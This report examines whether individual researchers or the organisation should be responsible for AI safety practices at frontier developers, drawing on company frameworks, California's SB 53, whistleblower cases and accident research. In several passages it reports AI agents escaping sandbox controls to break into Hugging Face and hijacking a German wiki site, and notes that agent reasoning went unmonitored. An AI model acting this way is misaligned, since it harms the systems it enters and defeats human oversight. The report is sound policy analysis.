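# Who should be responsible for AI safety practices inside the organisations that build AI

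## What AI safety practices are and who can be made responsible for them

AI safety practices are the routines that companies use to keep the artificial intelligence they build from causing serious harm. They matter most at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rulebook for such dangers, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

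In this report, a safety practice is a repeatable act meant to lower the risk from an AI system, such as a test that staff run before every release. A statement of values does not count. Frontier developers adopted many of these practices voluntarily, and lawmakers have since begun to require some of them, for instance in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). People still disagree about who inside a company should ensure that the practices are carried out. Some would make each researcher and engineer responsible, while others would put the responsibility on the organisation, meaning its structures and incentives.

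### The main practices

In a pre-release test for dangerous abilities, testers try to get a model to do something harmful before the public can. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets in advance which scores signal danger. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. Its biological tests cover five stages of developing a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions on how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 notice, Astra was the first model to cross the company's "Critical" line for hacking ability, and the company then had to add stronger safeguards.

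Monitoring means that software, and sometimes staff, watch a model in use for misuse and for behaviour nobody asked for. OpenAI widened its monitoring after July 2026, when AI agents it was evaluating escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use in which a model can operate tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead at about 20% and reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

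An incident report records what went wrong and passes it to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or the public. Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident for the company's safety and alignment teams to review (alignment is the effort to make models behave as their makers intend). The company publishes clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI set up this process after Reuters reported that company officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site and chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company answered that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already made public. A developer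 in California must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

A launch review gives the evidence to the people who decide about release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, reads the test results and a report on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for better safeguards.

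Finally, a company can stop a launch or the training of a model. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. A company can set an automatic trigger for stopping or leave the decision to somebody's judgement. Anthropic once had a trigger that required it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company replaced this with more flexible responses in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in a one-sided promise while competitors continued. Without the trigger, stopping depends more on who at Anthropic makes the decision.

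### Where responsibility can sit

Individual researchers and engineers are closest to the work. They write the tests, read the unusual log entries and are often the first to know that something is wrong. Training, codes of ethics and personal checklists are individual-level measures, meant to change what each person knows, believes or chooses.

A specialist safety team does testing and monitoring full-time, but a company can easily reorganise it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relies on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had spread the team's work across existing groups, though OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

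A company can also give the job to a named executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, gives it to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models, checks whether the policy has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (in *AI Act Documents*) makes executives who run research or products responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not run those areas, supports and monitors the company's risk management.

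The board of directors, often acting through a committee, sits above the executives. It is the furthest from the work, but it can overrule the chief executive and set rules long before any particular launch.

All of these people are affected by incentives, such as pay, promotion and deadlines inside the company and legal penalties from outside. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of how companies handle the ethics and safety of AI, describes a change in why staff do the tedious work of documenting how models behave. They used to do it mostly out of personal conviction. More recently, some companies have made it part of employees' performance targets, and people have kept doing it. California's statute carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and forbids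 developers to retaliate against staff who report serious dangers. A less tangible influence is safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in everyday work.

### Duty, authority, resources and blame

When people say that someone is responsible for a safety practice, they can mean any of four things. Duty is the task of making sure the practice happens. Authority is the power to decide, even when others object. Resources are the staff, money, information and computing time the task needs. Blame is the penalty someone faces if the practice does not happen, such as a reprimand, a lost bonus or a fine.

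Companies often assign duty, authority, resources and blame separately. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the duty to judge whether safeguards suffice, but the authority lies with the company's leadership, which can reject the group's advice. Deng and colleagues found firms in finance, recruitment and healthcare that had formally required fairness testing (checking whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others) without assigning anyone who had the skill to do it, so the duty came without the resources. Blame can also be separate from the other three, since the California fine falls on the company no matter who inside it skipped the step.

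Sometimes it is unclear who holds a safety duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, gave the chip maker NVIDIA 50% on whether every key risk has an owner, because its document describes clear roles but names no risk owners. The grade covers only the published document, and NVIDIA may well have risk owners it does not list.

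A responsibility structure is an arrangement that gives a named person, team or committee the duty, authority and resources to reach a goal. The definition leaves out blame because a company can punish someone after every accident and still have no such structure, while a company with a working structure can go long periods without punishing anyone.

### What it means to implement a practice

A safety practice takes effect in three steps. The company *adopts* the practice when it writes it into a policy. Staff *do* it when they carry it out in daily work, under ordinary pressure, in a way that can change a decision. The practice is *effective* when it lowers the risk. A company may say that it has implemented a practice that it has only adopted. Here, "implemented" means that staff do the practice, whether or not it is effective, so a test that staff run on time but whose result could not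 delay anything does not count.

California's lawmakers made a similar distinction. They require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and they bar it from making materially false statements about whether it follows that framework.

Sociologists who study organisations call a gap between these steps decoupling. The unstaffed fairness tests are a case of decoupling between policy and practice. A gap can also open between practice and result, when people do the work faithfully but the risk stays much the same. OpenAI had kept its agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, before they reached Hugging Face, and it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

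Both gaps are hard to see from outside. The second is harder because the worst harms are rare, so their absence proves little. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures. The evidence on everyday practice is also limited. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the research is a good guide to how practitioners describe their work but offers weak evidence about what would change it. Much of it concerns fairness, transparency and privacy, with comparatively little on catastrophic risk.

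### An example: the test that runs late

Suppose a company has announced a launch date for a new model. Its test of whether the model can help with biological weapons takes ten working days on the finished model, and the result is due five working days before the launch, in time for the review. The training team promised the finished model fifteen working days before the launch but delivers it only eight working days before, so the result will arrive two working days after the launch. The company can postpone, launch without the result, cut the test short, or test an unfinished version and hope that the last stretch of training changed little.

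The engineer who runs the test knows all this on the day the model arrives. If responsibility rests on individuals alone, much depends on what the engineer does next. A well-trained engineer will see that there is time for the quick automated questions but not for the slow trials with human experts, which are there to check the quick ones. However, the engineer cannot move the launch date and, with forty colleagues on the same project channel, may assume that somebody else has raised the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

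A safety team can move people onto a test, ask for more computing time and refuse to present a partial result as complete. If the team only advises, though, its head must still persuade the head of product to act on its advice, which is harder when the head of product also sets the team's budget. This is why independence, meaning a safety team's freedom from the people whose work it checks, matters.

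If a named executive must approve releases, a model cannot ship without that person's signature, and they are responsible for any decision to delay it. The pressure to meet the launch date remains but falls on that executive, who may sign based on a partial result and will have to defend that choice later. The European code would add a second executive, who has no product to ship, to question the risk assessment.

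The board will probably hear about the late test afterwards, if at all. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's periodic risk reports before sharing them with the board. The board must also approve a report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. A board can influence what happens after one late test mostly through rules it set beforehand. If the directors have already ruled that no model is released without its test results, the executive can cite that rule.

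If the training team earns a bonus for the launch date and nobody earns anything for the test, the team that caused the delay loses nothing by it and the tester looks like the obstacle. The law counters this incentive, but only weakly. In California, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it launches. The top fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue, and a postponed launch could easily cost more. In Europe, a company that has signed the code may deliver its full safety report up to 15 business days late if the regulator believes it is acting in good faith. It must still submit, without delay, its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and those are hard to write without the test.

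Suppose the company launches anyway and somebody uses the model to do harm. This raises a moral question about who deserves the blame and an empirical question about which assignment of responsibility would have got the test done in time. The answers can differ, since the engineer who kept quiet may deserve some blame even if no amount of pressure on engineers would make late tests rarer. Similarly, a rule that makes an executive answer for every missed test may work even if it sometimes punishes the executive for a colleague's mistake. The empirical question is the main one here, and blame matters to it where the prospect of being blamed changes what people do.

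## The case for making each researcher responsible

Some people think researchers and engineers should treat the safety of what they build as a personal duty, and that training, codes of ethics and professional norms are the way to get them to do so. Most who hold this view still think organisations matter, and many also want laws, but they look to staff because they expect lawmakers to be slow and companies to protect themselves. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in The Hill).

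### What researchers know and care about

The argument from knowledge is that researchers are close enough to the work to see problems first. A manager hears about a problem later, in a summary, and a regulator later still. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees "see AI's risks first". Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, warned in a post that nobody can build advanced AI safely if "the people closest to the risks are afraid to speak" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

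Being close to the work helps only if someone is checking it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after it had caught them breaking out of their confinement to work together. In the German wiki case, company officials reportedly knew what had happened, but the public learned of it from outside investigators.

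The main objection to the argument from knowledge is that a researcher can know about a risk but lack the authority to act on it. Tomek Korbak, dismissed at the same time as Wang, says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's own documentation describes as harder to monitor. Pachocki may have thought the release acceptable on balance, but a junior researcher with the same worry could probably have achieved little alone.

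A company could give researchers the authority they lack. In some hazardous industries, any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe, and an AI company could similarly let any tester hold up a launch. But this would change the company's structure, and the tester's judgement would count because the organisation had decided that it should.

The argument from motive is that safety depends partly on what people do when nobody is checking. A rule covers only the cases that the people who wrote it foresaw. If a rule requires testing before release, an engineer whose test is late could comply by testing an unfinished version, which may reveal little about the model that ships. An engineer who only wants to comply may welcome this loophole, but one who wants to know whether the model is dangerous will object to it. Supervision does not solve the problem, because a manager can rarely tell a thorough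 search for dangerous abilities from a lazy one when both find nothing.

There is some evidence that people in AI hold such norms as their own. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The survey relied on self-reports, and it counted departures, but someone who would resign over a harmful product will not necessarily spend an extra week on a dull test.

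### Refusing, resigning and speaking out

Researchers who cannot give orders still have leverage because they can refuse to work, which is one answer to the objection about authority. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there are not enough of them to go around. Belfield explains this with the idea of bargaining power from labour economics, meaning the ability to impose costs on the other side while bearing your own. AI companies depended on people they could not easily replace, and paid specialists with little experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Large technology firms also sell to the public, so bad publicity hurts them.

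The standard example of employee pressure is the protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Google's part in the programme became public in March 2018, and in April some 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. That same year, 50 researchers pledged to boycott a South Korean university over its links to an arms manufacturer, and the university soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

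These were collective actions, and a single engineer who refused to work on Maven would have had very little effect on Google. The campaigns also had a visible target, a named contract or partnership, whereas perhaps five people know about a skipped test, and it looks like a scheduling problem. Within months, after learning that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, two employees wrote that relying on staff to fight each bad project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

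Belfield also noted that few technology workers belong to unions and that many have signed agreements not to disclose what they know. Such agreements became a public issue in 2024. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress writing to OpenAI's chief executive, described contracts under which departing employees would lose all the shares they had earned if they ever criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. William Saunders, who also resigned from OpenAI, told US senators that he had "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions by itself (Saunders, 2024). Both signed the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism.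 The signatories were defending the individual's freedom to speak, but they did so by asking companies to change their behaviour.

Resignation also removes the person most likely to object next time. Its effect depends on who leaves. A company that loses the people who run its largest training runs may have to delay a model, but it can lose a safety researcher and still launch on schedule. So the staff who know most about a risk may not have the most leverage.

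The dismissals at OpenAI show how exposed safety staff can be. The company said that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, and says he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Outsiders cannot settle which account is right. But the researchers also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to work as they had before. Such fear would weaken the argument from knowledge even if OpenAI's reasons were good.

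Greater numbers and higher rank do not fully solve the problem. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed a letter about slowing AI development, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Yet the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of setting the pace because, they wrote, each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). If founders and chief scientists feel unable to slow down alone, an engineer's conscience is unlikely to be enough.

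In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Earlier that month, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether unreleased models were safe. Nothing in the public record shows that staff pressure caused the delay.

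### Legal protection for staff who speak out

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. They did little for the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the dangers the signatories feared were not illegal. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. Employers must tell them their rights and provide an anonymous reporting channel, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Once an employee has shown that the company more likely than not broke these rules, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did.

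The protection is narrower than its advocates wanted. A task force convened by the governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. After bargaining with the industry in the final weeks, legislators made it much harder to qualify, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. In the National Law Review's description, the law expressly shields employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response. The engineer who runs the late test would probably qualify. An engineer who trains the model and notices something alarming might not, even though, on the argument from knowledge, this person often sees the problem first. The law also covered few companies initially. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly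 known developers above the law's computing-power threshold.

A federal bill would protect AI whistleblowers, including current and former employees and contractors. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger, whether or not the company had broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending that November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even under a broad law, retaliation would be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove it in the position of a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

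### Norms that arrive before the rules

One argument for relying on individuals is that legislation is slow. Google reversed course on Maven within three months, while the federal whistleblower bill has been pending for a year and a half. In the podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin urges staff to object loudly and, if necessary, resign, and says that "there often just won't be time to wait for governments". Norms can also spread quickly among people who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Several thousand AI researchers signed a set of principles drawn up at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and other groups produced more than a dozen more.

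Signing a principle does not put it into practice, though. A commitment to develop AI safely does not specify how many days a biological test needs or who can postpone a launch. Belfield left open whether a larger field would stay as cohesive. Newcomers would not all have spent years at the same small conferences, but university courses in AI ethics might make them more engaged.

The 2017 meeting took place where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Advocates of professional responsibility cite that earlier meeting more often than any other precedent. It began with individual scientists in 1971, when the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to Berg's plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues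 publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and researchers largely complied although no law required it. About 150 people then met at Asilomar and agreed that work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger.

Organisations also played a large part. Berg's group was a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which gave its request standing. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded and required institutions to set up committees to review experiments. A laboratory that ignored the rules risked losing its grant. The biologists' situation was also easier in some ways, because relatively few laboratories had mastered the technique and most depended on public money. A frontier AI developer that pauses may lose customers to a competitor, and no common funder can hold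 that competitor back.

Engineers' codes of ethics are a similar mixture. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put the public's safety first. If an employer overrules them in a way that endangers life, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The duty falls on the individual engineer, whose licence a state board can withdraw. But the code has force partly because the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the plans for many buildings and bridges. A developer who dismisses an engineer for refusing to sign still has to find another who will. AI researchers have no such licence, and no law makes a launch depend on a researcher's signature. Many engineers in American manufacturing also work without a licence, because states exempt them.

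### The problem of many hands

Another argument for individual responsibility is moral. If only "the organisation" is responsible, perhaps nobody is. Dozens of people contribute to the launch of a model, including those who train it, choose the tests or summarise the results, and the executive who signs off. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of saying who is responsible in such cases the problem of many hands. Writing about government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that the usual solutions "distort the notion of responsibility". Blaming whoever is at the top ignores the possibility that this person did not know what subordinates were doing, and blaming the whole group ignores the difference between the person who pushed for a decision and the person who fought it.

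Thompson preferred personal responsibility, under which people are responsible for a result if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In the case of the late test, the engineer who kept quiet might say that somebody else would have raised the problem, but that is a weak excuse from someone who did not check. Being unable to move the launch date is a better excuse, but only for the launch, not for keeping quiet. The executive who knew that the result was missing and signed anyway has little excuse. Personal responsibility also covers the people who design an organisation's processes, including whoever designed one in which a test could not delay a launch.

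The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers can treat software errors as unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own a system while denying liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers. Blaming the computer has become easier now that AI agents act on their own for long periods. OpenAI said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "slipped out of control", a description that doesn't mention the people who decided how to confine them.

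Particular people inside a large organisation can therefore deserve blame. The prospect of blame will lead some to speak up earlier, because they expect to be held responsible for staying silent, but it may lead others to keep their doubts out of writing so that they can later say they did not know.

### What the view predicts

If responsibility belongs with individuals, training and codes of ethics should change what staff do even when the company's structure stays the same. Engineers with the training should finish more tests and report more incidents than similar colleagues without it, and the difference should last for more than a few weeks. People who feel personally responsible should also report a problem even when forty colleagues could report it instead.

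If safety practices depend mainly on individual researchers, then when a committed tester moves to another company, testing should become more careful there and less careful in the team they left. If their replacement does the work equally well because the job comes with time, staff and a fixed place in the launch schedule, the organisation deserves most of the credit.

If researchers' leverage depends on how scarce they are, we should expect companies to give way more often to staff they cannot easily replace, and less often as hiring becomes easier or AI systems take over more of the research. It would be strong evidence against making each researcher responsible if researchers who knew and cared about a risk regularly failed to get a test done, while less committed staff elsewhere ran the same test routinely because their company had given someone the authority to insist on it.

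## The case for making the organisation responsible

Others would put the responsibility on the organisation. They accept that researchers often see a risk first and care about it, but point out that an engineer whose test is late still cannot move the launch date. In their view, staff carry out a safety practice reliably only when the company has given somebody the time, money and authority for it, and testers then do not need to be unusually brave. Much of the support for this view comes from people who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, which have investigated their own failures for far longer than AI companies have.

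### Accidents that start with earlier decisions

In *Human error*, an article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining accidents. Managers who take the "person approach" blame forgetful, careless or reckless staff, and respond with frightening posters, retraining, extra procedures and punishment. Those who take the "system approach" expect people to make errors and see the errors as consequences of working conditions. They try to improve the conditions and build defences against the errors that remain. Reason thought the person approach missed that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people.

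Reason also separated active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the danger, such as pilots and nurses, and usually take effect at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers leave in the system, such as understaffing, a tight deadline or an alarm nobody trusts. They can go unnoticed for years. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

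The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The crew had made an obvious mistake, but *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) reports that they also had too much work and too few people, and that managers were pressing them to meet a strict docking schedule at Dover. Those conditions made mistakes more likely on every crossing. Reason concluded that people in higher positions have more opportunity to create such conditions.

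In the case of the late test, the engineer's silence would be the active failure. The latent conditions would include a schedule with only five spare working days and a launch process that didn't require the result. The people who designed them may never have met the engineer. The company could reprimand or retrain this engineer, but the next one would face the same choice.

Some figures support Reason's account. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, examined 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52% of them as human performance problems, yet by Reason's estimate the plants' operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Faulty procedures or documents made up 43% of the human performance problems, the largest group. Lack of knowledge or training accounted for another 18% and failure to follow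 procedures for 16%, so better training and discipline could still have addressed many of these problems.

Identifying a root cause also takes judgement, because an investigator who looks for an earlier management decision can nearly always find one. Reason admitted that the theory would fail if people could recognise latent conditions only in hindsight. At an AI company, anyone can look for these conditions before a launch goes wrong by checking the launch schedule for tests with no slack.

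### Safety as a property of the whole system

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned for. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore treats safety as a problem of control in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). In her approach, called system safety, designers decide which states the system must never enter, such as a runaway chemical reaction, and set limits on its behaviour to prevent them. They then make sure someone or something can enforce each limit. The system includes managers as well as machines and their operators.

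Leveson's example is the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, which killed 15 people. The operators had some outdated or broken equipment, inadequate procedures and a control board that gave them inaccurate information. Company audits had identified serious risks, but nobody had acted on them. Managers discouraged staff from reporting problems upwards, and responsibility and authority were so diffuse that corporate leaders exercised little oversight. More careful operators would not have fixed most of these problems.

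The first attempts to apply these ideas to AI concerned systems already in use. One of these, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), sets out seven of Leveson's lessons, including that an operator's error is a product of the operator's environment. One of its examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its test driver was looking at a phone. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine do the work.

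According to Dobbe, whoever controls a system needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. In the late-test example, the engineer has the goal, can see that the test is late and understands why that matters, but has no way to act. The executive can act but may not know the test is late. The company could let the engineer hold the launch, or automatically notify the executive whenever a test falls behind. Urging both of them to care more would not give the engineer the power to act or the executive the information.

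Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies are repeating mistakes that other industries made before their disasters. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Many AI safety techniques improve one component, for example by adding a filter to a model, and Kroll and colleagues say these often end up "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to users. They borrow the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. For example, prosecutors charged the Uber test driver with negligent homicide, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim.

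Kroll and colleagues think hypothetical future AI gets more attention than it deserves, so the catastrophic harms in frontier developers' policies are not their main concern. But a deadline can reduce the time for a biological weapons test just as it can for a fairness test. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, have since applied Leveson's method to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

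All of this evidence comes from other industries, and none of it shows whether AI companies with better structures run more tests. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews, whom researchers often hold up as models of safety, know almost everything technical about their work. AI developers do not, and because they cannot set a limit against a danger that nobody has discovered, they still depend on curious researchers to find such dangers.

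### Incentives, turnover and specialist offices

The argument from incentives is that people whose company rewards them for launches will tend to put launches first, even if they are not greedy or careless. Reason observed that spending on production has fairly certain results, while spending on safety may have no visible results for years. News about production also comes quickly and is often good, while news about safety is irregular, mostly bad and sometimes misleading.

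Suppose one skipped test in fifty would have revealed a serious danger. A team that always skips its tests launches on time, and forty-nine times out of fifty it misses no serious danger. Its members will come to feel from experience that skipping is safe. An engineer who warns of a danger will also usually be wrong, which makes the next warning easier to ignore.

Official statements about safety do not remove this pressure. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to the launch of a new section of the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues conclude that when safety conflicts with an organisation's other goals, some people will not put safety first unless safeguards require them to. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI companies, where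 targets reward releases and growth while safety reviewers have no veto. They do not estimate how many companies this describes.

A company that runs many tests under many deadlines cannot count on every tester to make even a small sacrifice each time, although some people do resist strong incentives. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement despite the money at stake.

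Making the organisation responsible can help safety practices continue when people leave. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, it lost its main technical contact with METR, an outside evaluator. A practice that depends on one person's knowledge and ability to persuade others may stop when that person leaves. A post with written duties, records and a budget can pass to a successor, who does not have to win the same arguments again.

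Structures can also disappear. OpenAI reportedly spread a safety team's work across other groups, and Anthropic replaced the trigger that would have required it to stop training. A structure will outlast the staff only if one executive cannot change it alone, for example because the board must approve the change or the law requires the post.

The German sociologist Max Weber supplied the argument from specialisation in *Economy and Society*, published in the early 1920s. Weber described modern administration as a set of offices, each with fixed duties, the authority to carry them out and a trained official who works full-time. The office exists apart from whoever holds it. On this account, an organisation that wants to reach a goal reliably should make the goal somebody's job. Weber was writing about government and business in general, but the argument applies easily to AI developers. A biological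 test interrupts the work of a researcher whose main job is to train a model, while a specialist runs such tests every day and gets better with practice at judging whether a model cannot answer or the question was badly put.

When a company assigns safety to specialists, everyone else may conclude that it is no longer their concern. Kroll and colleagues report that organisations with strong safety records spread safety duties widely but make it clear who is accountable for each decision. An AI company could likewise expect every engineer to report problems while making one person accountable for whether a given test is run.

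### Five ways to make the organisation responsible

A company can name an owner for a safety practice, make it a required step, protect time and money for it, attach a veto to it, or change what the company rewards. Each should make staff more likely to do the work, but in a different way.

Naming an owner for a safety test removes the excuse that somebody else was dealing with it. Colleagues know whom to ask about the test, and the owner knows that they will ask. Naming an owner is a weak measure on its own, since an owner who cannot get staff or delay anything may just become the person to blame.

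Requiring a safety test makes it the default, so someone has to argue for skipping it, usually in writing, rather than for running it. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 safety text that urged engineers to design factory machines so that a worker had to perform the safe act before the machine would continue. An AI company could build its release software the same way, so that nobody could publish a model until the system had a test result for that exact version. If the software accepted results from other versions, a test of an unfinished model would be enough.

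Protected time and money for safety work directly address the latent conditions. When a project runs late, managers often make up the time by cutting safety work. The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and it sank in 1968. Kroll and colleagues treat this as an example of the danger of rushing, though nobody has established for certain why the submarine sank. In the late-test example, the company could set the launch date at fifteen working days after the training team delivers the finished model. A late delivery would then delay the launch without shortening the test.

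A veto allows a bad result to change the decision. Kroll and colleagues distinguish between permission to raise a concern and an organisation's prior agreement to treat that concern as decisive. Without that agreement, staff have to argue the matter afresh each time, usually when the pressure to launch is greatest. Engineers at the contractor that made the booster rockets for the shuttle *Challenger* warned against launching it in cold weather, but they lacked the power to stop the launch. Veto holders also need to be independent of the people who want to launch, so that they can use the veto freely.

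Software companies already use a limited version of this. In site reliability engineering, a discipline Google developed to keep its services running, a team agrees in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate. A service that should work 99.9% of the time, for instance, may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up the budget, it may have to delay new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but they must then explain why in a written review, which discourages them from doing so. Kroll and colleagues say this works because leaders have committed in advance to value reliability over the next release. They add that reliability serves a company's long-term interests but safety does not always, and that when it doesn't, the commitment may have to come from regulation.

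Changing rewards can influence people whom the other measures miss, such as the training team that delivered the model late. Reason (1997) argues in the chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture* that rewards change behaviour most reliably when they follow soon after it. Delayed rewards have doubtful effects, he argues, and delayed punishments can breed resentment. An annual safety bonus may therefore achieve less than promptly crediting a team for delivering a model early enough to test. Rewards can also distort the work. If a company pays staff by the number of tests they run, they will probably run more of the easy ones.

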